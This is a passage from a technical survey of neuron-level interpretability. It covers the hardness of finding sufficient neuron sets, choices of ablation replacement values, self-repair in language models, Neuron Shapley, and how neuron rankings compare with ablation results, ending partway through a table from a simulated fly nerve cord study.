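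A stricter test of sufficiency can restore the equivalence. Under this test, a set is sufficient only if the prediction holds for every combination of values that the removed neurons could take between zero and their actual outputs. P alone then fails, because H might be at full strength. The only minimal sufficient set is PQ, so P and Q both have 100% recurrence, in agreement with ablation. Hadad and colleagues set a similar requirement for their circuits, using verification software to prove that a circuit still works for all the values that the removed components take across a continuous range of inputs. This is far more demanding than testing the circuit once with those components set to zero.

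### How hard the sets are to find

Testing whether a neuron is necessary takes one ablation, but most questions about sufficient sets are much harder. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving every case of it would also solve a large family of difficult problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out which questions about neurons in multi-layer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) are NP-hard.

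| Question about one input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does removing this neuron alone change the output? | One test |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-hard |
| Is there a minimal sufficient set of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient sets are there? | At least as hard as finding one |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-hard |
| Do at most $u$ neurons include a member of every sufficient set? | NP-hard |

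The proof for the second question uses the hard problem of finding $k$ people in a group who all know each other. It represents the group as a network with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. A pair's neuron fires only if both people's neurons are kept, and the output neuron fires only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons fire. For $k = 4$, the output needs six pairs, so a sufficient set of 12 neurons (six pair neurons, four person neurons, the input and the output) exists only if four people all know each other. A method that always found small sufficient sets quickly would therefore also solve the original problem quickly. The network has only four layers, so finding small sufficient sets is hard even in shallow networks.

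The last row of the table is what Adolfi and colleagues call a *necessary circuit*, a group of neurons that has at least one member in every sufficient set. The name can be confusing because a necessary circuit need not contain a necessary neuron. Among the six neurons, A and B together form a necessary circuit, although neither is necessary on its own. Checking whether one neuron is necessary is easy, but finding a small necessary circuit is hard.

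For networks where extra neurons never hurt, a single minimal set is easy to find. The researcher goes through the neurons once and removes each one that isn't needed for the prediction, which takes 2,048 tests for a layer of ResNet-50 outputs. For networks where extra neurons can hurt, Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal set when its size doesn't matter. They suggest looking instead for a *quasi-minimal* set, which is sufficient and has at least one member whose removal would break it. To find one, the researcher lists the neurons in any order and removes them from the front. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron causes failure. A binary search finds such a point in 11 tests for 2,048 neurons.

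The neuron that the search identifies may still be unimportant in the full network. For example, if the six neurons are ordered A, C, D, E, B, N, the search stops at the set NBE and identifies E, which has a Banzhaf index of 1/32.

Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feature is in *any* minimal set, even for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when an input rises. So although one test can establish that a feature's recurrence is 100%, there may be no practical way to tell whether it is above zero. Aziz lists the Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel and Banzhaf indices as NP-hard to compute exactly even for systems like the simple head with N, A and B, which adds up fixed contributions and compares the total with a threshold. A complete list of the minimal sets makes the first two easy to compute, but the Banzhaf index is still hard because the researcher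 has to count the larger sets that the minimal ones generate.

Adolfi and colleagues define a *gnostic neuron*, named after the "grandmother neurons" of neuroscience, as one whose output reaches a chosen threshold on every input in one collection and stays below it on every input in another. Finding all such neurons is quick because it only requires running the network on both collections and reading off the outputs. But the definition includes no condition on what happens when the neuron is removed. A neuron could fire for every airplane and for nothing else, yet have no effect on the head's output. Adolfi and colleagues mention that the problem would still be easy if an ablation test were added to the definition.

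These hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier. For the indices, random sampling of combinations often gives good estimates. Exact answers are also feasible for a small group of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues show this for checking whether a prediction survives every possible removal within such a group. The ten neurons that Poyatos and colleagues highlighted for each dataset have only 1,024 combinations. Testing all of them with the other 2,038 neurons left in place would show whether any of the ten can compensate for each other's removal, but not whether neurons outside the group could replace them.

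## What ablating a neuron measures, and what it misses

Ablation gives more direct evidence of a neuron's importance than a recurrence count, but the result depends on which output the researcher measures, which value replaces the neuron's activation, and how the rest of the network responds. Ablation can make a neuron look vital when it carries no information about the picture, or useless when it helped produce the prediction.

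### Measuring the damage

Let $f$ be the intact network and $f_{\setminus j}$ the same network with a replacement value for the output of neuron $j$. The *damage* $D_j$ can be a fall in accuracy, a rise in loss or a fall in the logit margin:

$$D_j^{\text{accuracy}} = \text{Acc}(f) - \text{Acc}(f_{\setminus j})$$

$$D_j^{\text{loss}} = L(f_{\setminus j}) - L(f)$$

$$D_j^{\text{margin}} = m(f) - m(f_{\setminus j})$$

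The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The margin $m$ is the correct class's logit minus a rival class's logit. Damage is positive if the neuron was helping.

With only two classes, the loss on one picture is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, so the measures are easy to compare. Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 2.5 on each of three pictures:

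| Margin before | Margin after | Prediction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | still correct | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.5 | still correct | 0.43 |
| 1 | −1.5 | becomes wrong | 1.39 |

Accuracy changes only on the last picture, and the loss hardly changes on the first. The margin is therefore the best measure of what a neuron contributes, though a large drop in the margin may not matter to someone who only uses the predictions.

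### What to put in the neuron's place

A researcher can replace a neuron's output with zero (*zero ablation*), with its average over many pictures (*mean ablation*) or with its output on another picture (*resample ablation*). In this example, a neuron always outputs about 5, and the correct class's margin is that output minus 3. In the last column, each picture gets the neuron's output on the next picture, and the third picture gets the output on the first.

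| Neuron's output | Margin, intact | Margin, zero | Margin, mean | Margin, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1.9 | −3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | −3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5.1 | 2.1 | −3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Zero ablation makes every prediction wrong, while the other two methods change almost nothing. The neuron works like the constant $b_c$ in the formula for the logit. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in language models, explains the difference by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation.

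Which result is right depends on what is being claimed about the neuron. The network depends on the neuron's output of 5, but that output barely helps to tell one picture from another, so it would be wrong to say that the neuron recognises the class. Mean ablation also has a weakness, because it can set a neuron to a value that the neuron never produces. If a neuron outputs 0 on half the pictures and 10 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 5.

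The choice of replacement value matters even more when a researcher replaces many components at once. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components linked to a language model's prediction gave results within seven percentage points of each other, whether the replacements were zeros, averages or resampled values. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Zeros preserved it most often because they also deleted the components that push against the prediction. A pruning mask on fixed weights also keeps some components and sets the rest to zero, so it may make a small set of neurons look more sufficient than it is.

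### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement does harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component carried. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of internal values that it never met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they use the constant that does the least damage:

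$$a_j^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(f(x;\, a_j = a),\ f(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f(x; a_j = a)$ is the network's output on input $x$ with neuron $j$ fixed at $a$, and the loss compares it with the intact network's output rather than the correct answer. The search for $a_j^*$ starts at the neuron's average and adjusts it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than $a_j^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, and resampling is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a_j^*$.

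Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In their task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that Mary gave someone an apple, and has to supply "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So at least two thirds of the damage that the usual methods measured came from the replacement value rather than from losing the original.

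Optimal ablation is still a lower bound, and Li and Janson concede that spoofing can remain, since every possible value may convey something to the later layers. The value $a_j^*$ can also be one that the neuron doesn't normally output.

### Values the network never met in training

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal values outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it is "pernicious" when it triggers behaviour that plays no part in the network's normal operation. In that case, a large ablation effect might come from a mechanism that the ablation activated.

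The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a rough check. For a single neuron with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it comes down to flagging a replacement value $a$ if

$$\frac{|a-\mu|}{\sigma} > 2$$

It then labels the intervention pernicious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two inputs. Zero is about 50 standard deviations from the average of the constant neuron above, so the check would flag setting that neuron to zero. But the neuron feeds straight into a sum, so zeroing it can't activate a hidden mechanism. A flag is a good reason to repeat the ablation with another value, but it doesn't show that the ablation activated such a mechanism.

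An intervention can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, but it is unclear how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that one team demonstrated the problem and another disputed how common it is. To test detection methods against a known answer, the paper adds pathways that have no effect on the test prompts to real models, then checks whether the methods identify which interventions activate them.

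### Fixed weights or retraining

The methods above leave the weights unchanged, so they measure how the existing network uses a neuron. Another kind of ablation removes something, retrains the model and compares it with the original. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) uses "ablation" in this sense for input features. Retraining shows how much performance would drop if a feature were unavailable. The new model learned without the feature, so it never receives strange values in its place.

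The two procedures can give opposite results. Zeroing the constant neuron ruins every prediction, but a retrained head can compensate fully by adding 5 to its own constant. Neuron D from the earlier example shows the same difference, because a retrained head can use D's copy, E, instead. Retraining is therefore suited to making a network smaller, while keeping the weights fixed is suited to explaining a decision the network has already made.

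### Causes that single ablation misses

Ablation with fixed weights still misses causes that have a backup, such as the redundant neurons A and B. The remedy is to remove two neurons together and compute their interaction:

$$\gamma = D(\text{both}) + D(\text{neither}) - D(\text{first}) - D(\text{second})$$

$D(\text{neither})$ is zero when the intact network is the baseline. The table shows three ways a head might combine two outputs $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1. The intact logit is 3 in every case.

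| Logit | D(first) | D(second) | D(both) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\max(a,b)$, redundant | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $3\min(a,b)$, jointly required | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| $1.5a+1.5b$, independent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

A positive $\gamma$ means that removing both neurons does more damage than the two single ablations combined. For the jointly required pair, the single effects add up to 6 logits, although at most 3 can be lost.

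Interactions in real networks can be large. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measured them for 44 pairs of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. All 44 interactions differed reliably from zero, and the largest were about 0.5 logits in one direction and 0.6 in the other.

A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs. Testing them all is a lot of work but possible for a small head, and it still wouldn't find every backup. If three neurons can each replace the other two, removing any pair does no damage, so $\gamma$ is zero for all three pairs.

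### Self-repair in language models

In a deep network, later layers can also react to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's *direct effect*, which is what it directly adds to the answer's logit, with its *total effect*, which also includes the reactions of later layers. The total effect was usually smaller, although it should be at least as large if an ablation also breaks later layers, as it might. Some later attention layers contributed more after the ablation, and other layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost logit.

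Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount repaired varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the model's internal values to a standard size. Removing a head tends to make those values smaller overall, so this step enlarges what remains.

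Self-repair also depends on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in six models from one family, comparing ablations that directly removed 0.5 logits of support for the right name. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the other components restored about 0.55 logits, so the margin ended up slightly higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not restored. Judged by the margin, the ablated heads would seem useless in the small model and important in the large one.

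Much of the difference came from two heads in each model that suppress the leading answer. In the smallest model, these heads normally lower the margin by about 1.1 logits, but they lower it less when the answer has less support. In the largest model, they normally lower it by only 0.2 logits, so reducing their suppression can restore little of the margin. The largest model still partly compensates for losses. In a separate test that removed 0.85 logits, its margin fell by 0.58, or by 0.88 when the team held the backup heads at their normal outputs.

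"Repair" may be a misleading word for this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true, where one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. They changed those neurons' signal in steps, on the scale

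$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $v$ is the replacement value, $m$ is now the midpoint between the neuron's outputs on a statement and on its opposite, and $\Delta$ is the second output minus the first. A dose of 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in a straight line between these doses, and 52 of the 68 worked against the main neurons.

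The scale also shows how crude zeroing can be. If the constant neuron outputs 4.9 on one picture and 5.1 on another, setting it to zero is a dose of 50 for the first picture.

Steady opposition does occur without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, but Gupta and colleagues measured almost a full logit of repair in its largest version, so this reversal can't explain repair in general. About a third of that repair came from weaker suppression, which fits the account by Ahmad and colleagues well. About half came from all the other components together, which may include further counterweights as well as true backups.

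Single ablation is a poor way to find a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to pick out eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by single ablation gave an AUROC of 0.60, barely better than guessing. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

Not every ablated component has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use for the concept of animacy, searched again and found almost nothing, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found self-repair in models for tabular data, but usually not after ablating early layers of one of them, TabPFN(2.5).

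In the single layer that Poyatos and colleagues pruned, redundancy is probably a bigger problem than self-repair, because removing one neuron doesn't change the activations of the others in that layer.

### False alarms

Ablation can also make a neuron look important when it has no real part in the task. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a network in which one node does the whole task, while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing either of the two makes the answer wrong, so each is necessary by the definition used here, but removing both changes nothing. If a wrong answer counts as damage of 1, then $\gamma = 0 + 0 - 1 - 1 = -2$.

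More often, the neuron does something useful that isn't specific to the function under study. If ablating it lowers accuracy on airplanes, it may detect airplanes, or it may keep the signal in a range that every class needs. Measuring the damage on other tasks helps distinguish the two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether language-model circuits are specific to a task as well as necessary for it. It repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero isn't a neutral value.

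The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to which inputs ablating it will affect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) zeroed every channel of ResNet-50 one at a time and summed the absolute changes in accuracy and loss. The 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% for 31%. One late channel responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. If a researcher ablated it and tested only images of ski slopes, the result would seem to confirm that it is a snow neuron, but the test would miss any effect on images of dog-like animals.

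### Neuron Shapley

To get beyond single ablation, Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, average a neuron's effect over many contexts (combinations of the other neurons), using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. They applied it to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, and replaced each removed filter's output with its mean. They kept the weights fixed, because even brief retraining for every combination would have cost too much. The procedure is:

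1. Put all the filters in random order.
2. Remove them one at a time and record how much accuracy falls at each step.
3. Stop when accuracy drops below a threshold, and count the remaining filters' effects as zero.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each filter's results.
5. After each round, continue only with filters that might be on either side of the cutoff for the top 100.

Stopping early and concentrating on the uncertain filters each made the method roughly ten times faster, but it still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou say it took about 45 million forward passes, although their 3,000 rounds with fewer than 1,500 removals each would require at most 4.5 million batches of pictures.

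Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 cut it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, so the drop depended on which filters were removed. Ghorbani and Zou also trained another network with *dropout*, which encourages redundancy by switching off random filters during training. That network withstood the removals better, but losing its top 30 filters still destroyed its performance.

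Averaging over contexts finds redundant neurons that single ablation misses. With $3\max(a,b)$, removing the first neuron causes no damage and removing the second causes 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. The values are also 1.5 each with $3\min(a,b)$, where the first removal causes 3 and the second causes none, and with $1.5a+1.5b$. The Shapley value alone therefore can't show whether a neuron is redundant, works only in combination with another, or works independently. Distinguishing these cases also requires $\gamma$ and the effect of ablating each neuron alone.

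Neuron Shapley also evaluates neurons in less varied contexts than its formula suggests. Removing a random 10% of the filters breaks Inception-v3, and the procedure counts the contribution of any filter removed after that as zero. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on networks that keep at least 90% of their filters. Sparse solutions keep far fewer neurons, so a high Neuron Shapley value and a high recurrence frequency describe a neuron's usefulness in very different contexts.

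*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) argues against using combinations with only a few layers present, because a trained language model needs most of its layers to work at all and results from so few layers distort the average. The paper's method evaluates each layer only in combinations drawn from a sliding window of neighbouring layers. This makes the scores more relevant to moderate pruning, but they are no longer averages over all combinations.

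Other recent estimators mostly try to reduce computation. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) keeps the random orders and early stopping, but takes extra samples for neurons with little data, so that a few low results don't eliminate an important one. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) is for networks that learn a function for each connection. It works through one layer at a time and prunes from the bottom up. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) avoids sampling by replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, which gives all the scores in one backward pass. This takes much less computation, but is probably least reliable for neurons that interact strongly, such as A and B.

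Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Repair With Shapley-Guided Search*, combine Shapley values with a multi-objective genetic search, the general kind of search that Poyatos and colleagues used. They reverse the order by first using the Shapley values to locate the neurons behind a defect, then searching for a repair that preserves the network's other abilities.

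## Experiments that compare neuron rankings with ablation

Nobody appears to have published a study that picks neurons by how often sparse solutions keep them, ablates those neurons in a trained classifier and measures the damage, so the available evidence is indirect. When researchers compared other rankings with ablation, rankings that estimate a neuron's effect on the output predicted the damage much better than rankings based on how strongly or selectively it fires. The closest test of recurrence itself uses a simulation of the nerve cells that make a fly walk. Two neurons recurred in every small circuit and were indispensable to the published one, but how often a third recurred depended on how much error the researchers tolerated.

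### Neurons that prefer one class

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether image classifiers depend most on neurons that respond to a single class. They ranked neurons by *class selectivity*:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average output on the class for which that average is highest, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average output on all the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that fires for a single class scores 1. When the team silenced neurons, selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell.

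Zhou and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the importance of individual units in CNNs via ablation*. They also silenced single units, but measured accuracy separately for each class. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on particular classes fell sharply. This is expected with many classes. If removing a unit from a network with 365 classes lowers accuracy on one class by 40 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.11 points. Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity does little to predict the overall loss of accuracy, but found that it helps predict the loss for individual classes.

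Amjad and colleagues (2018) removed neurons one after another in ranked order, without putting any back. This can expose redundancy that single ablation misses. Across a whole network, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. Within a single layer, it was positively related to performance, at least in networks with ReLUs, so part of the earlier disagreement may have come from comparing neurons in different layers. The recurrence counts of Poyatos and colleagues avoid that problem because they cover only one layer.

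Later experiments, such as the ski-resort experiment by Bau and colleagues, have confirmed that removing a few units can damage recognition of one class and largely spare the others. But a neuron's preference for a class still doesn't establish that the network depends on the neuron to recognise that class. The choice of outcome matters just as much for recurrence, because a pooled count could agree poorly with the fall in overall accuracy and still identify neurons that are vital for one or two classes.

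### Large weights

Pruning methods often assume that large weights are the important ones. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested this on LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their ablation removes one connection rather than a whole unit. They ranked all the weights by size, then set each one to zero in turn and ranked them by how much accuracy fell.

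On two standard sets of photographs, the top tenth of one ranking shared at most about 25% of its members with the top tenth of the other. Chance would give 10%. A LeNet trained on charts of futures prices reached 42%. (The printed formula can't have produced the figures for the lower tenths. It counts newcomers to an overlap that eventually contains every weight, so it would have to average 100% over the ten intervals. For the top tenth, it does give the ordinary overlap.)

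Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The test sets contain 6,000 pictures, so accuracy can change only in steps of 1/6,000. ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, so a very large number of them must tie when ranked by ablation. Chen and colleagues concede that removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and that the overlap is most reliable for LeNet.

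Their other two tests gave more evidence that large weights matter. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth cut ResNet-18's accuracy on one dataset by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. In the third test, they set a tenth of the weights to zero, froze them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The network recovered from losing any tenth except the largest. In the two ResNets, most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights, though removing the largest weights also takes away a lot of the network's capacity.

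The same ranking can therefore look poor when weights are removed one at a time and much better when they are removed in groups, with or without retraining. Poyatos and colleagues also remove neurons in groups, using masks, and retrain the head. Their recurrence ranking might agree poorly with single-neuron ablation even if it reliably identifies neurons that are hard to replace.

Comparing the overlap between the two rankings with the overlap expected by chance would still be a good first step. Among 2,048 neurons, the ten with the highest recurrence and the ten with the largest ablation effects would share 0.05 neurons on average by chance, and the probability of sharing two or more is about one in a thousand. Even a small overlap would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, although most of the recurring neurons would still lack support from ablation.

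### Stable rankings that fail

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven ranking methods more directly in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, using five language models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. They ranked the rows of the models' weight matrices. Each row produces one output number, so setting a row to zero is a zero ablation of a neuron in the sense used here. They removed the lowest-ranked rows in one experiment and the highest-ranked rows in another, without retraining.

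Some rankings use only the size of the weights or the average strength of a row's output. *Wanda*, a pruning method, multiplies the size of the weights by the typical size of their inputs. Two others are *attribution* methods, which estimate how much each row affects the prediction. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a zero baseline to the actual values, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards and divides it among the rows of each layer. A consensus ranking averages each row's positions in the two attribution rankings.

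The outcome is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The two smallest models score about 17 and 13 when intact. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of its rows removed. The second column shows how closely a ranking from 8 text samples matches one from 128, with 1 meaning identical order.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
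|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Weight size | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average output | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity near that number is no better than guessing. Removing the rows with the weakest average output therefore left the model unable to predict text, while removing the rows that the consensus ranked lowest left it impaired but working. In all five models, the attribution methods were far better at finding dispensable rows.

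The last column is less informative. Every method wrecked the model, including random selection, so the difference between a score of 1 million and one of 8 million means little. The two figures for random selection should also be about equal, but they differ by more than 100,000. The experiment is good evidence about which rows a model can spare, but much weaker evidence about which rows it needs most.

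The result most relevant to recurrence is that a ranking's stability was a poor guide to its accuracy. Wanda and average output ranked rows almost the same way from 8 samples as from 128, but both misjudged which rows were dispensable. LRP did much better, although it was the least stable of the five methods with a stability score. Weight size is an even clearer example of a stable but inaccurate ranking, because it uses no samples and so can't vary with them.

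Recurrence is also a measure of reproducibility, so it could fail in the same way. Unlike average output, though, recurrence comes from a mask search that checks how well each small network performs.

Agreement between methods was more useful than the stability of a single method. When Eswar and colleagues removed only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients placed in the lowest 30%, perplexity was just 10.7. Part of this advantage is because fewer rows meet both conditions, so less of the model is removed.

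### What fires with a class and what drives it

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared neurons' firing with their contribution to the output of an image classifier. They used ResNet-50, which Poyatos and colleagues had used as a frozen feature extractor, but kept its original head. They again used integrated gradients, this time to calculate how much each channel (the convolutional equivalent of a neuron) raised or lowered the top logit for each of 50,000 photographs.

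They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few recurring patterns. Each pattern, or *mode*, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. They trained the autoencoder without class labels, then found the mode that best matched each class and ran two tests. One test removed the mode's strongest channels, and the other removed all the other channels in the layer. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with modes learned from activations, which record only how strongly channels fire.

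The contribution modes identified the channels that a class depends on more reliably. Removing fewer channels destroyed recognition of the target class, and accuracy on a random other class fell less. Removing the strongest 2% of channels from the two modes that best matched the black widow spider class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. A network that kept only the selected channels could recognise just the chosen class. Melander and colleagues plot the comparison against the share of channels removed, so there is no single figure for how well either ranking agrees with ablation.

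Contributions predict the effect of ablation better than activity does partly because a contribution is already an estimate of how the logit would change if the channel's output changed. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the estimate remains accurate when many channels are removed at once.

In the deeper half of a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the team removed channels from the activation modes that best matched a class. Surprisingly, this damaged other classes more than that class. They suggest that these channels carry information about a class but work against it, as inhibitory nerve cells can. The sample was fairly small, with ten classes in each of six trials per layer and ten pictures per class. In another part of the network, the final layer's modes matched the classes closely, but removing them affected the target class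 no more than others.

These results affect how to read the heat maps that Poyatos and colleagues drew for their recurring neurons. A neuron that responds to the fingers in pictures of a hand gesture may raise the head's score for that gesture, lower it or leave it unchanged. The neuron's recurrence doesn't show which, because each new head can learn to use the same activity to raise or lower the score.

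### Whether survivors matter more

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests whether the features, or learned patterns, that survive pruning are more important than those that don't, using language models from three families. It trains sparse autoencoders on each model before and after pruning and compares the features they learn. A feature counts as robust if it has a close match in the pruned model and as fragile if it doesn't. Ablating one feature at a time changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount for both groups, in all six combinations of model and pruning condition.

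This result is a reason to be cautious about inferring importance from survival under pruning. It doesn't refute recurrence as a measure of importance, because the procedure removed individual weights, while the features are patterns spread over many neurons. The pruning also didn't select features directly for their usefulness to a class, as a mask search would.

Pruning also changes how much an ablation reduces accuracy. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared dense and pruned versions of a vision transformer by replacing a random 10% of their nodes with average values. The nodes include neurons and whole parts of attention heads. The table shows how much of its own original accuracy each version kept.

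| Version | Accuracy before ablation | Share of that accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 76% |
| Dense, with the same extra training but no pruning | 81.6% | 74% |
| 70% of weights pruned | about 80% or more | 50–55% |
| 90% of weights pruned | about 62% | 1–2% |

The second row rules out extra training as the main cause. With 70% of its weights removed, the model classified images almost as well as before but had much less redundancy. A neuron could look essential in a sparse solution because pruning had eliminated whatever would compensate for its loss, even though ablating it in the original network would do little harm. Ablating recurring neurons in the solutions on a Pareto front would therefore reveal little about how much the unpruned classifier depends on them.

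The effect isn't universal. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* found that ablating a single feature did less damage after pruning in two of three models and slightly more in the third. Removing one feature is a much milder test than removing a tenth of all nodes.

Zhang also provides evidence in favour of mask searches, as long as the weights stay fixed. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduced the dense model's decisions about that class. To check the circuits, Zhang pruned 70% of the model's weights without retraining, then restored some of them for one class at a time. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the weights in the alligator circuit.

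Across all the classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the fall in log-probability with one pruning method and 81% with another. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Five scores ranked weights individually by their importance to a class, and restoring the weights chosen by the best of these scores undid about 65%. So the search found combinations that a ranking of single weights missed. A recurrence count loses some of this information because it records how often each neuron appears but not which neurons appear together.

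Zhang's *shared core* is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of a model's class circuits, so it is based on recurrence across classes. In the dense model, the core holds 2.66% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 1,970, compared with about 140 for random circuits of the same sizes. That is far too many to be due to chance. But high recurrence across classes is evidence against a class-specific role, such as helping the model tell an alligator from a lizard.

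### Recurrence in a simulated fly

The closest thing to a test of recurrence is a study of a biological network. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation of 4,604 neurons, based on a map of the connections in a fly's nerve cord. A current into one of these neurons makes the motor neurons fire in a walking rhythm. An earlier team had already cut the simulation down to 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three *interneurons* (numbered 277, 617 and 1167), which connect other neurons to each other.

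Mahdavi and colleagues always kept the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, because a search could otherwise meet its criteria by removing the neurons that define the task. They tested different sets of the remaining neurons in 32 trials that the search had not used, with randomly varied parameters. A trial succeeds if the rhythm score is at least 0.5.

| Neurons kept | Number | Average loss of rhythm | Successful trials |
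|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulated and motor neurons only | 145 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Published circuit | 148 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| Published circuit without any one interneuron | 147 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Published circuit with neuron 86 added | 149 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| Published circuit with 86 in place of 1167 | 148 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| Random sets that include the three interneurons | 221 | 0.009–0.024 | 32 of 32 |
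| Random sets that omit all three | 221 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |

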